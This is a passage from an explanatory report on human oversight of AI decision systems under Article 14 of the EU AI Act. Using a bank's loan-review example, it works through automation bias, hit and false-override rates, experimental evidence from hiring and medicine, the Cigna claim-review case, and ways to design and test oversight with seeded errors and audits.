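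Under Article 99, a provider or deployer that breaches these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so one with a turnover of €20 million would face a fine of at most €600,000.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) conclude in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that failing to make overseers aware of automation bias is punishable, but this breach may be harder to prove than a missing stop button. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision does not reveal its cause. Showing a bias takes many decisions, and re-enacting them as an experiment would be slow and expensive.

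Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect authorities and courts to rely on expert witnesses who review the working conditions. An expert might look at what the provider told the officers, or at the time stamps of their decisions. Two hundred approvals at ten-second intervals would suggest that an officer had barely reviewed the cases. Experts can only check this if the logs still exist. The six-month minimum for keeping them is short if a borrower's difficulties take a year to appear, although financial services law may require a bank to keep its records longer.

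### Criticism of Article 14's wording

To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, in this case automation bias. They find the choice somewhat arbitrary because overseers are prone to other biases too, including *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even after it has proved more accurate than a person. Their larger complaint is that the article requires awareness of automation bias but doesn't require that the bias be reduced. Providers may conclude that an on-screen notice is enough.

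Article 14 places the duty to address automation bias only on providers, although deployers have more control over the problem. A provider designs the screen, but a bank using the system decides how many files an officer handles, how tired the officer is by late afternoon and whether anyone checks the results. Psychological research links all of these factors to automation bias. Article 26, which covers deployers, does not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier would close this gap by reading the two articles together, so that the "training" and "support" a deployer owes its overseers include help against automation bias. This reading is plausible, but no court has confirmed it.

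Laux and Ruschemeier also reject the idea that a warning is enough, because Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*, and that word means nothing if nobody checks whether the warning works. A provider could reply that Article 14(4) requires it only to "enable" overseers, and that what they do afterwards is up to them and the bank. I would side with Laux and Ruschemeier if authorities had a figure against which to judge effectiveness, but there is none.

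Making overseers more suspicious can also increase mistakes. Their *hit rate* is the share of wrong outputs that they correct, and their *false override rate* is the share of right outputs that they wrongly reverse. Suppose a stern warning raises the bank's hit rate from 50% to 60% and its false override rate from 1% to 2%. The officers now correct 50 more of the 500 wrong recommendations but reverse 95 more of the 9,500 right ones, so the bank makes 45 more mistakes a month. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that Article 14 may encourage providers to make overseers more suspicious, while deployers and applicants bear the consequences. They add that lawmakers may have accepted some human error to keep decisions in human hands.

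Both rates can be calculated only if someone knows the right answer. The bank takes years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it usually never learns whether a refused applicant would have. In recruitment, people can disagree even about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which a provider treats a system as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. An employer invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test, but an overseer might reasonably consider a difference of one person fair. EU discrimination law relies more on context than on fixed ratios, and it would not bind the overseer to the provider's threshold.

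The main defence of Article 14's wording is that it has to fit credit scoring, border control and medical devices alike. A hit rate that is acceptable for holiday rotas would be unacceptable for insulin doses, and an eight-minute review is impossible for a system that acts in milliseconds. Laux and Ruschemeier accept much of this, agreeing that measures fixed in advance for every use would miss important context. They propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements can change as the evidence does. They also acknowledge that industry interests may capture the standards.

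The defence justifies omitting a single number but not omitting measurement altogether. Article 13 applies to just as many uses, yet it requires every provider to state its system's accuracy, using metrics suited to that system, without setting a general minimum. A similar rule could require deployers to measure and record how often their overseers catch errors. Laux and Ruschemeier call empirical testing of each oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard" but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will want to impose the cost on every high-risk system. The bank would have to do most of this testing itself because the results depend on its staff and workload, but Article 26 does not expressly require it to.

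## How often human overseers catch a system's errors

Loan officers make the bank's decisions more accurate only if they correct more wrong recommendations than they spoil right ones. The result depends on the share of the model's outputs that are wrong (p), the officers' hit rate (h) and their false override rate (f):

error rate after review = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)f

The first term covers the errors that officers miss, and the second covers the errors that they create. At the bank, p is 5%, so 500 of the 10,000 recommendations are wrong. If the officers have a hit rate of 40% and a false override rate of 2%, they miss 300 of the wrong recommendations and reverse 190 of the 9,500 right ones. The bank then makes 490 mistakes instead of 500, so paying people to read all 10,000 files reduces the total by only 10. With a hit rate of 70% and a false override rate of 1%, the officers miss 150 errors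 and add 95, for a total of 245 mistakes, about half as many as the model makes alone.

Review reduces mistakes when ph > (1 − p)f, or equivalently when h/f > (1 − p)/p. For the bank, (1 − p)/p is 95/5, so officers must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. The first group's ratio is 40/2 = 20, just above that threshold. Equivalently, more than half of all overrides must be correct, and 200 of this group's 390 are.

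Improving the model makes this condition harder to meet. Suppose an update cuts the model's error rate to 1%, and the first group of officers, who were slightly useful before the update, keep working in the same way. They correct 40 of the 100 wrong recommendations but reverse 198 of the 9,900 right ones, so the bank makes 258 mistakes where the model alone would have made 100.

The formula counts all mistakes equally. If preventing a wrong output mattered five times as much as avoiding a false override, the required ratio at the bank would fall from 19 to 3.8. Review that produces many false overrides can therefore make sense where a missed error could kill someone. But a regulator still needs to look at results. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), calls human oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and ten fewer mistakes in 10,000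 decisions would be a weak basis for claiming that.

### Sensitivity, thresholds and rare errors

A bank cannot simply tell its officers to raise h and lower f, because the two usually rise and fall together. Signal detection theory explains why, and Laux and Ruschemeier cite work by Langer, Baum and Schlicker that applies the theory to the oversight of AI.

After reading a file, the officer suspects to some degree that the recommendation is wrong. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average, but some look normal, and some correct ones look odd. The officer overrides a recommendation when the suspicion passes a certain *threshold*. With a lower threshold, the officer catches more errors but also overrides more correct recommendations. *Sensitivity* is how well the officer can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. It depends on skill, time and what is in the file, and raising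 it is the only way to catch more errors without also overriding more correct recommendations.

The standard model assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in each group. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. It equals z(h) − z(f), where z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. The first group of officers has a d′ of 1.80 and the second has 2.85. The table shows what happens at the bank when officers with the lower sensitivity change only their threshold.

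| Officers | Hit rate | False override rate | Errors missed | Errors added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 0% | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| First group (d′ = 1.80) | 40% | 2% | 300 | 190 | 490 |
| First group, more suspicious | 70% | 10.1% | 150 | 960 | 1,110 |
| First group, best threshold | 23.1% | 0.56% | 385 | 53 | 438 |
| Second group (d′ = 2.85) | 70% | 1% | 150 | 95 | 245 |

Officers make the fewest mistakes if they override a recommendation only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. Since 19 in 20 recommendations are right, what officers see in the file has to be at least 19 times as typical of a wrong recommendation as of a right one. Few files meet that standard for officers in the first group, so the policy that minimizes their mistakes lets through 77% of the errors. This is a concern because the law relies on officers to catch errors that testing has missed.

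People are worse at noticing things they seldom see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that imitated baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany would correct a discriminatory system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

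The researchers first needed applicants whose true performance they knew. In February 2023, 528 members of the public added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for doing a job. They also played a lending game. Each borrowed 100 points (worth €4.30), which grew to 300, and then decided how many to repay. On average, they completed 61 sums and repaid 108 points.

The researchers used these results to train two models for hiring and two for lending. The "fair" model in each pair used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly.

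That summer, each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to work without AI, 474 to work with the fair model and 477 to work with the generic one. The AI groups saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade for each applicant. The researchers told the group with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

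Even when the model's recommendation for one applicant was as strong as possible, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair model no more often than the generic one, and neither model improved their choices.

| Average result of the chosen applicants | No AI | With generic model | Generic model's own choices | With fair model | Fair model's own choices |
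|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: points repaid | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring: correct sums | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance. Loan officers who overrode 45% of recommendations at random would have a hit rate and a false override rate of 45%. They would correct 225 of the bank's errors and add 4,275 new ones. The experiment did not measure these two rates, but the professionals' results suggest that their overrides were not much better than random.

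The advice still affected whom they chose. Without AI, being the woman in a mixed pair raised an applicant's chance of selection from 50% to about 54%, other things being equal. The fair model removed that advantage. The generic model shifted choices towards men, but the researchers' two accounts differ on how far. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that it led to discrimination against women. In the detailed results of their longer report, women kept a smaller advantage overall, but it reversed among male professionals. The effect on nationality is clearer. The generic model made Italians less likely to be chosen, while the fair model did not change German professionals' bias against Italians.

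The setting was artificial, as five minutes of sums is a poor substitute for a job, and some of the professionals objected to the characteristics they had to judge by and to the format of the advice. The models also had an advantage because the candidates were the same 528 people whose data had trained them. With new applicants, the gap between the models and the professionals might have been smaller. The result on oversight is harder to attribute to these limitations, because the professionals had received an explicit warning about the generic model and still gave its grades as much weight as the fair model's.

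### The University of Washington experiment

In a 2025 experiment at the University of Washington, participants followed the AI much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people in the United States across 16 occupations. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men, two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers discarded any decision that included the fifth candidate, so each remaining decision selected two men from one group and one from the other.

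The AI was simulated, which let the researchers set its bias. In the moderate condition, it favoured White candidates about as often as three real language models had in a separate test, or favoured the other group equally often. In the severe condition, it recommended candidates from one group only. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
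|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied a moderate bias almost exactly and resisted a severe one about one time in ten. The pattern was similar for low-status jobs. Participants who called the advice poor were protected from its influence only to a limited extent. Those among them who saw only non-White candidates recommended for high-status jobs were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates than without advice.

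In this experiment, the four serious candidates were equally good, so any three of them were a reasonable choice and participants lost nothing by following the AI. A moderate bias shows up only across many shortlists, and each participant saw at most four, so even a careful participant could hardly have noticed it. The professionals in the European experiment judged applicants who really differed, and had their own opinions about which differences mattered. This may be why they mostly ignored the AI's advice, while the participants in this experiment followed it so readily.

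Wilson and colleagues recruited participants from an online panel rather than from hiring departments. Real recruiters might resist the system more, but they might also have less than four minutes.

### People with AI compared with AI alone

Before these experiments, researchers had noticed that adding a person to a good system can make it worse. Green and Chen (2019) gave people pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the score did not make their decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them.

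Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. The break-even condition predicts much the same, because overseers have to be more selective when the system is better.

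Most of those experiments used older and weaker systems, so the averages are now mainly of historical interest. Trials with language models have been more favourable to AI as an assistant, although the first prominent one was discouraging. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave difficult cases to 50 doctors. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

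In later trials, AI improved doctors' performance. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a second trial by Goh's group, in which GPT-4 raised doctors' scores on decisions about patient care but made them slower. It also covers a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors did better with an AI opinion whether it came before or after their own. Doctors with AI did not reliably beat the AI alone in either trial.

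These trials show that AI can help doctors, but this doesn't mean doctors catch the AI's errors. A doctor who accepted every suggestion from a very accurate model would perform much better but catch none of its errors. To measure oversight, researchers need to look separately at the cases where the AI's advice was wrong.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

Researchers can get enough such cases by planting them. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and even very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

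Doctors with some training in AI did better, but errors in the AI's advice still lowered their scores. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. All of them diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

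If the three unaltered cases went equally well in both groups, the planted errors cost about 28 points on each case they affected. That sounds alarming, but half of the advice was wrong. With errors in one case in twenty, as at the bank, the average loss would be about 1.4 points, and good advice in the other 19 might easily make up for it. (A 2026 trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested accuracy cues as a remedy and raised scores by 7.6 points.)

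Other researchers have used errors that a model makes on its own. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

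The same physicians did less well as overseers. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them (64.6%). That probably overstates how often they catch errors, since it leaves out the questions that both got wrong. When they judged that at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases. On the 192 questions that three physicians each assessed, the published figures imply that the AI alone was right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians may have ended up less accurate than the AI alone.

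The most encouraging result comes from lung pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. With AI, their diagnoses improved more often than they worsened. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and it misled a pathologist into adopting its error in only 12 of those.

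This means the model rarely led pathologists to abandon a correct diagnosis, but they may not have caught all of the other 108 errors, since a pathologist may have made the same mistake unaided.

Evidence from ordinary clinical work is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some specialists received a chatbot's report on a patient before the consultation. The researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes who had received a report, and did little better than chance. The doctors were evidently not copying the reports wholesale, but the notes cannot show whether they noticed mistakes in the reports.

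### Why overseers fail

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error caused by automation bias: following wrong advice, and failing to act because the system gave no prompt. A loan officer makes the first kind by approving the software's mistaken refusal of a loan. The officer would make the second kind if the software flagged doubtful files and the officer stopped checking the rest.

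A common explanation for missed errors is that attention is limited. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) traces this account to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military. People with several things to do spend less effort on whatever seems to be working. When a model is right 19 times out of 20, this is a sensible use of an officer's time, but it is also how the remaining errors get missed. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more when an output is harder to verify, and junior staff accept wrong outputs more often than specialists do.

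Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors made with AI assistance. This percentage doesn't show whether AI assistance raised or lowered the total number of errors. If AI had cut the total by two thirds, patients would be better off even if automation bias caused half of the remaining errors.

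Distrust of a system also does harm. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the professionals they studied suffered from algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and the professionals' low earnings support this. An officer who distrusts the model already has a low threshold for overriding it, so a warning about automation bias would be the wrong remedy.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice made their estimates more accurate overall. But when they judged whether the share was above or below 25%, in 560 assessments with AI, the advice led them to correct 29 wrong judgments and abandon 38 right ones. Under time pressure, the share of abandoned right judgments stayed at about 7%, but the resulting errors seemed larger, though there were too few cases for a formal test. The study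 also provides little evidence about reviewers who don't have time to read everything relevant, such as a bank officer who gets four minutes for a file that needs eight and never reaches the employer's letter.

Overseers may lose the skills they need to catch errors as they get used to working with AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the decline. If AI was the cause, that is a problem for human oversight, which assumes that people can still do the work themselves.

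Overseers also need to learn from their mistakes. In follow-up interviews, some professionals in the European experiment complained that they never found out whether their decisions or the AI's had been right. The bank's officers would be in much the same position.

Even an overseer who notices an error may have reasons to leave it alone. The 13 professionals interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own sense of fairness, they put the company first. The experiment contained such a conflict, since the generic model's choices would have earned them more than the fair model's. Similarly, a loan officer whose bonus depends on repayments has a reason to catch wrong acceptances, which cost the bank money, but gains little from catching wrong refusals, which mostly harm the applicant.

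### Cigna's claim reviews

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna reviewed a system's output too quickly to catch many errors. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) obtained internal records on the system, called PxDx, for *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica. The software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for that diagnosis. It passed mismatches to a company doctor, who could sign the denials in batches without opening a patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

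At that speed, one officer could clear the bank's 10,000 applications in three hours and twenty minutes. The hit rate and the false override rate would both be close to zero.

Cigna disputed the account. It said that PxDx was simple sorting software rather than AI, that it sped up payment for routine procedures, and that nobody was refused care because the reviews took place after treatment. Whether PxDx was AI matters little here, since a signature given in 1.2 seconds is no better a check on a simple rule than on a neural network. The reviews did not prevent treatment, but patients could still be left with the bill. The speed of the reviews doesn't show how many denials were wrong. Patients had to find that out by appealing, and former employees told ProPublica that Cigna knew many would pay instead.

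## Designing oversight and testing that it works

Cigna's doctors could overrule PxDx, but at 1.2 seconds a claim they had no real chance to do so. The number of errors reviewers catch depends largely on how their organisation arranges the work, and the organisation will not know that number unless it tests the reviewers.

### Separating the task from its oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for planning oversight. Its twenty authors, from fields such as computer science, psychology and law, developed the framework from a seminar in Germany in summer 2025. They call oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

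Their framework separates the *task layer*, where people and the AI system do the work, from the *oversight layer*, where people watch that work and step in. At the bank, the task of deciding on loans involves the model, the officers who use its recommendations, and the bank's lending rules and targets. Oversight has its own goals, tools, staff and rules. A loan officer belongs to both layers, since she performs the task when she decides on an application and oversees it when she overrides the model or reports a fault. Overseers are also responsible for more than the model. If the bank pays officers by the number of files they finish, the fault is in how the task is organised, and improving the model won't fix it.

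Gaube and colleagues then divide oversight into at least three levels, which might look like this at the bank:

| Level | Who | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real time | Loan officers | Single applications | Override a recommendation before the letter goes out |
| System | An analyst | Results over weeks, by group | Have the model retrained, or change the officers' screen or workload |
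| Compliance | A compliance officer | Complaints and reported faults | Require a correction, or stop the model |

If a model recommends refusing a loan applicant because of her parental leave, the loan officer can override the recommendation and report the override. The analyst then compares error rates and finds that the model does much worse on applicants with career breaks. The compliance officer decides whether this amounts to unlawful discrimination. If the loan officer reports nothing, the analyst and the compliance officer may not learn of the problem until applicants complain.

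The framework also gives conditions for a successful intervention. The employer's letter has to be in the file, the officer has to notice it, and she has to realise that it makes the gap harmless. She then needs the authority to override the model and a way to do it in time.

One of the paper's examples is an AI system that scores recorded job interviews. It transcribes poor audio badly, especially when the applicant's first language isn't English, and then underrates the applicant. The hiring manager gets a warning about poor audio, while a technician monitors scores across groups. Writing down who did what revealed that each overseer might leave a problem to the other. The paper applies its template to four such uses to see whether it is practical. That is a reasonable first step, but it doesn't show how many errors a bank's officers would catch.

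### What different arrangements cost

Reading all 10,000 applications at ten minutes each takes about 1,667 hours a month, the full working time of ten officers. The weaker officers from the earlier example, with a hit rate of 40% and a false override rate of 2%, avoid ten mistakes, or one for every 167 hours of reading. The better officers, with rates of 70% and 1%, would avoid one for about every six and a half hours of reading.

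The table shows what the weaker officers could achieve under different arrangements. It assumes that they judge independently of each other, that their two rates stay the same, and that 300 of the model's 500 errors are among its 2,000 lowest-confidence recommendations.

| Arrangement | Hours a month | Errors missed | Errors added | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
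| One officer reads every file | 1,667 | 300 | 190 | 490 |
| One officer reads the least certain fifth | 333 | 380 | 34 | 414 |
| One officer reads every file, and a second must confirm each override | 1,732 | 420 | 4 | 424 |
| Two officers read every file, and a third breaks ties | 3,435 | 324 | 11 | 335 |

The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends several such measures in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026 for EU institutions to assess their own oversight. The checklist cites no experiments on the individual measures, and the evidence from other sources is uneven.

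### Judging before seeing the output

An officer can record a provisional decision before seeing the model's recommendation. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a guide that the Dutch data protection authority (AP) published for consultation, gives an example that shows why this might help. An interviewer concludes that a candidate lacks leadership qualities, but an algorithm has given the same candidate a 9 based on a cover letter. The interviewer may start to doubt a sound judgment because a number is easier to defend than an impression.

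*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the order of human and AI judgments with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to give their own judgment before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a lower threshold for disagreeing than a better ability to spot errors. At the bank, where 19 in 20 recommendations are right, a general reluctance to agree could easily add more mistakes than it removed. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors benefited from an AI opinion whether it came before or after their own, which also suggests that the order matters less than one might expect.

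If writing down each provisional decision took two extra minutes, the bank's officers would spend an extra 333 hours a month on it. The bank would also get a record of how well its officers judge on their own.

### Sending only uncertain cases to people

Many models attach a confidence score to each output. If the bank's officers read only the 2,000 recommendations with the lowest scores, the work falls to 333 hours, and the table shows a better result than when they read everything. Errors make up 15% of these recommendations instead of 5%, so an override is more likely to be right. The officers also see fewer correct recommendations that they could wrongly override.

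However, nobody looks at the other 200 errors, which the model made with high confidence. The applicant on parental leave could well be among them, because the model cannot distinguish her gap from a year of unemployment, so the gap would not lower its confidence. In its 2025 report on oversight, the EDPS calls it a flawed assumption that systems will hand unusual cases to people. One of its examples is Babylon Health's symptom checker, which was used alongside a British health service. The country's care regulator reported in 2018 that the checker had missed signs of serious conditions such as heart attacks.

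Routing has worked well in breast cancer screening, where two radiologists traditionally read every scan. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 Swedish women either to this standard procedure or to screening in which an AI risk score decided whether one or two radiologists read the scan. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI-supported group and detected at least as many cancers. But at least one radiologist read every scan, even those with the lowest scores. By contrast, the decisions on the bank's 8,000 unread applications would probably count as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR.

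A random sample would at least show the bank some of the errors it was missing. Reading 200 of the 8,000 would take 33 hours and find about five confident errors a month, enough to reveal a common fault eventually but far too few to protect most applicants.

### A second reviewer

For decisions with a high impact on people, the EDPS recommends that more than one person check the case independently, with a documented way to break ties. In the table, this arrangement produces the fewest mistakes. It avoids 155 more mistakes than a single officer would but takes 1,769 more hours, or about eleven hours per additional mistake avoided.

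In a less time-consuming version, a second officer reviews only the 390 files in which the first has overridden the model. This takes 65 hours and removes nearly all of the false overrides, but it also cancels 120 of the 200 correct ones. The total number of errors falls, while more of the model's errors reach applicants. The second review may also discourage overrides, since only officers who disagree with the model must convince a colleague.

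Both calculations assume independence, which is hard to achieve. Two officers with the same training may miss the employer's letter for the same reason, and a third won't help if nobody knows that the model misinterprets parental leave. The bank can preserve some independence by hiding each officer's decision from the others until all have decided. The EDPS also suggests recording how often operators disagree. If two officers never disagree, probably one is copying the other or both are approving everything.

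### Workload, rotation and the power to stop

At ten minutes a file, an officer can review at most 48 files in an eight-hour day. The EDPS recommends a maximum quota per shift, no other duties during oversight work, and breaks after demanding decisions. There is little direct evidence for any particular quota, and the earlier study of pathologists under time pressure offers little guidance on officers who have to leave documents unread. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly, so a quota achieves little if the bank pays a bonus for exceeding it.

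Rotation is meant to stop reviewing from becoming a habit. People are bad at watching passively for long periods, but reading loan files is more active than watching a monitor, so findings about monitoring may not apply. Rotation would have a clearer benefit if each officer spent one day a month deciding files without the model's recommendation. This would add little work, because the files need a decision anyway, and it would keep officers practising the skill they need for oversight. The fall in detection at the Polish colonoscopy centres suggests they could otherwise lose that skill.

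Officers also need the authority to act on what they find. The EDPS cites the English exams regulator, Ofqual, which used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The EDPS therefore wants operators to be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal when a fault is systemic.

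Protecting staff from reprisal for halting the system isn't enough if the bank can't keep up without it. The bank receives about 476 applications per working day. If an officer needs 20 minutes to decide one without the model, a day's applications take 159 hours, and ten officers have only 80 hours between them. The queue would grow by about half a day's applications every day, and managers would press to turn the model back on before anyone had found the fault. The bank needs spare staff or a simpler backup rule for days when the model is off. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a related concern among members that a kill switch for a faulty system could also block payments that depended on it.

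### Testing with seeded errors, logs and samples

Whichever arrangement the bank chooses, it can measure the hit rate with *seeded errors*, known mistakes hidden among real cases. It might take 100 closed files for which it is fairly sure of the right decision, for instance because the borrower repaid in full or several experts agree. It changes the names, reverses the model's recommendations and spreads the files over a month's work without telling the officers which they are. It stops the decision letters for these files from going out and counts how many of the 100 recommendations the officers override.

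If the team catches 70 of 100 seeded errors, its true hit rate is probably near 70%, but a somewhat better or worse team could have got the same result by chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 60% to 78%. At those rates, between about 110 and 200 of 500 real errors a month would get through. Using 400 seeded errors would narrow the interval to 65–74% but raise the reading time from 17 hours to 67.

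The false override rate is harder to measure this way. Suppose the bank also plants 100 correct recommendations and the officers reverse one. The interval is then 0.2% to 5.4%, or from 17 to more than 500 false overrides a month. The override log is a better source because it contains every false override. Experts can re-examine all 390 overrides in about 65 hours and count the ones that were wrong.

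Seeding errors tests only whether officers catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. If the planted errors are obvious, officers will look better than they are. Officers also take extra care during a test, but this matters less if the programme is permanent, because the extra care may last too. The EDPS recommends injecting anomalies regularly, provided this neither affects individuals nor impairs the operators' work, and recording both accuracy and speed. AESIA is stricter and would not use forced errors in live operation.

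Samples of finished decisions can reveal errors that nobody anticipated. The EDPS gives 10% as an example sampling rate and wants the sample to include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. At the bank, that means auditing 1,000 files, which would take 167 hours. If officers catch 40% of the model's errors, the sample would contain about 30 that they missed. The auditor should judge each file before seeing what the model and the officer decided, or the audit will have the same bias as the review.

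An override rate tells the bank very little without these checks. In each of the following cases, officers override 100 of 10,000 recommendations, or 1%:

| Situation | Model's errors | Correct overrides | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very accurate model, excellent officers | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| The bank's model, officers who override only obvious errors | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| The bank's model, officers who override at random | 500 | 5 | 590 |

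A regulator who saw only the 1% override rate could not tell perfect oversight from oversight that makes things worse. Setting a target for overrides would not help, since officers could meet it by reversing a few decisions at random. The EDPS lists override frequency and the error detection rate as possible indicators, but only the error detection rate requires seeded errors or audits to measure.

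The tests also go out of date. The EDPS recommends re-evaluating the oversight procedure whenever the system changes, because an update can make earlier training obsolete. By the error formula above, officers who slightly improved the old model's results can also make a more accurate model's results worse.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

A system with well-tested oversight may still be one that should not be in use. Ben Green, who co-wrote the 2019 pretrial experiment mentioned earlier, made this argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies that restrict fully automated decisions, protect human discretion or require meaningful human input, and found that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Green also found that the policies make it easier for an agency to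 adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm, because the agency can point to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes. The public gets a false sense of security, and the agency and the vendor escape some of their responsibility.

Green would move the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the algorithm's role in the decision and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Under this rule, the bank could not present its weaker officers as a serious safeguard and would have to defend the model on its own merits.

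The Dutch data protection authority (AP) warns that focusing on the process of human intervention can hide the fact that a decision is itself unethical. In its hypothetical example, an insurance claims intermediary tells both the algorithm's designers and its human assessors not to favour policyholders too often. The assessors could follow every recommendation about time and training and still treat people unfairly. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) holds that a system that needs frequent intervention to work properly should not be in production.

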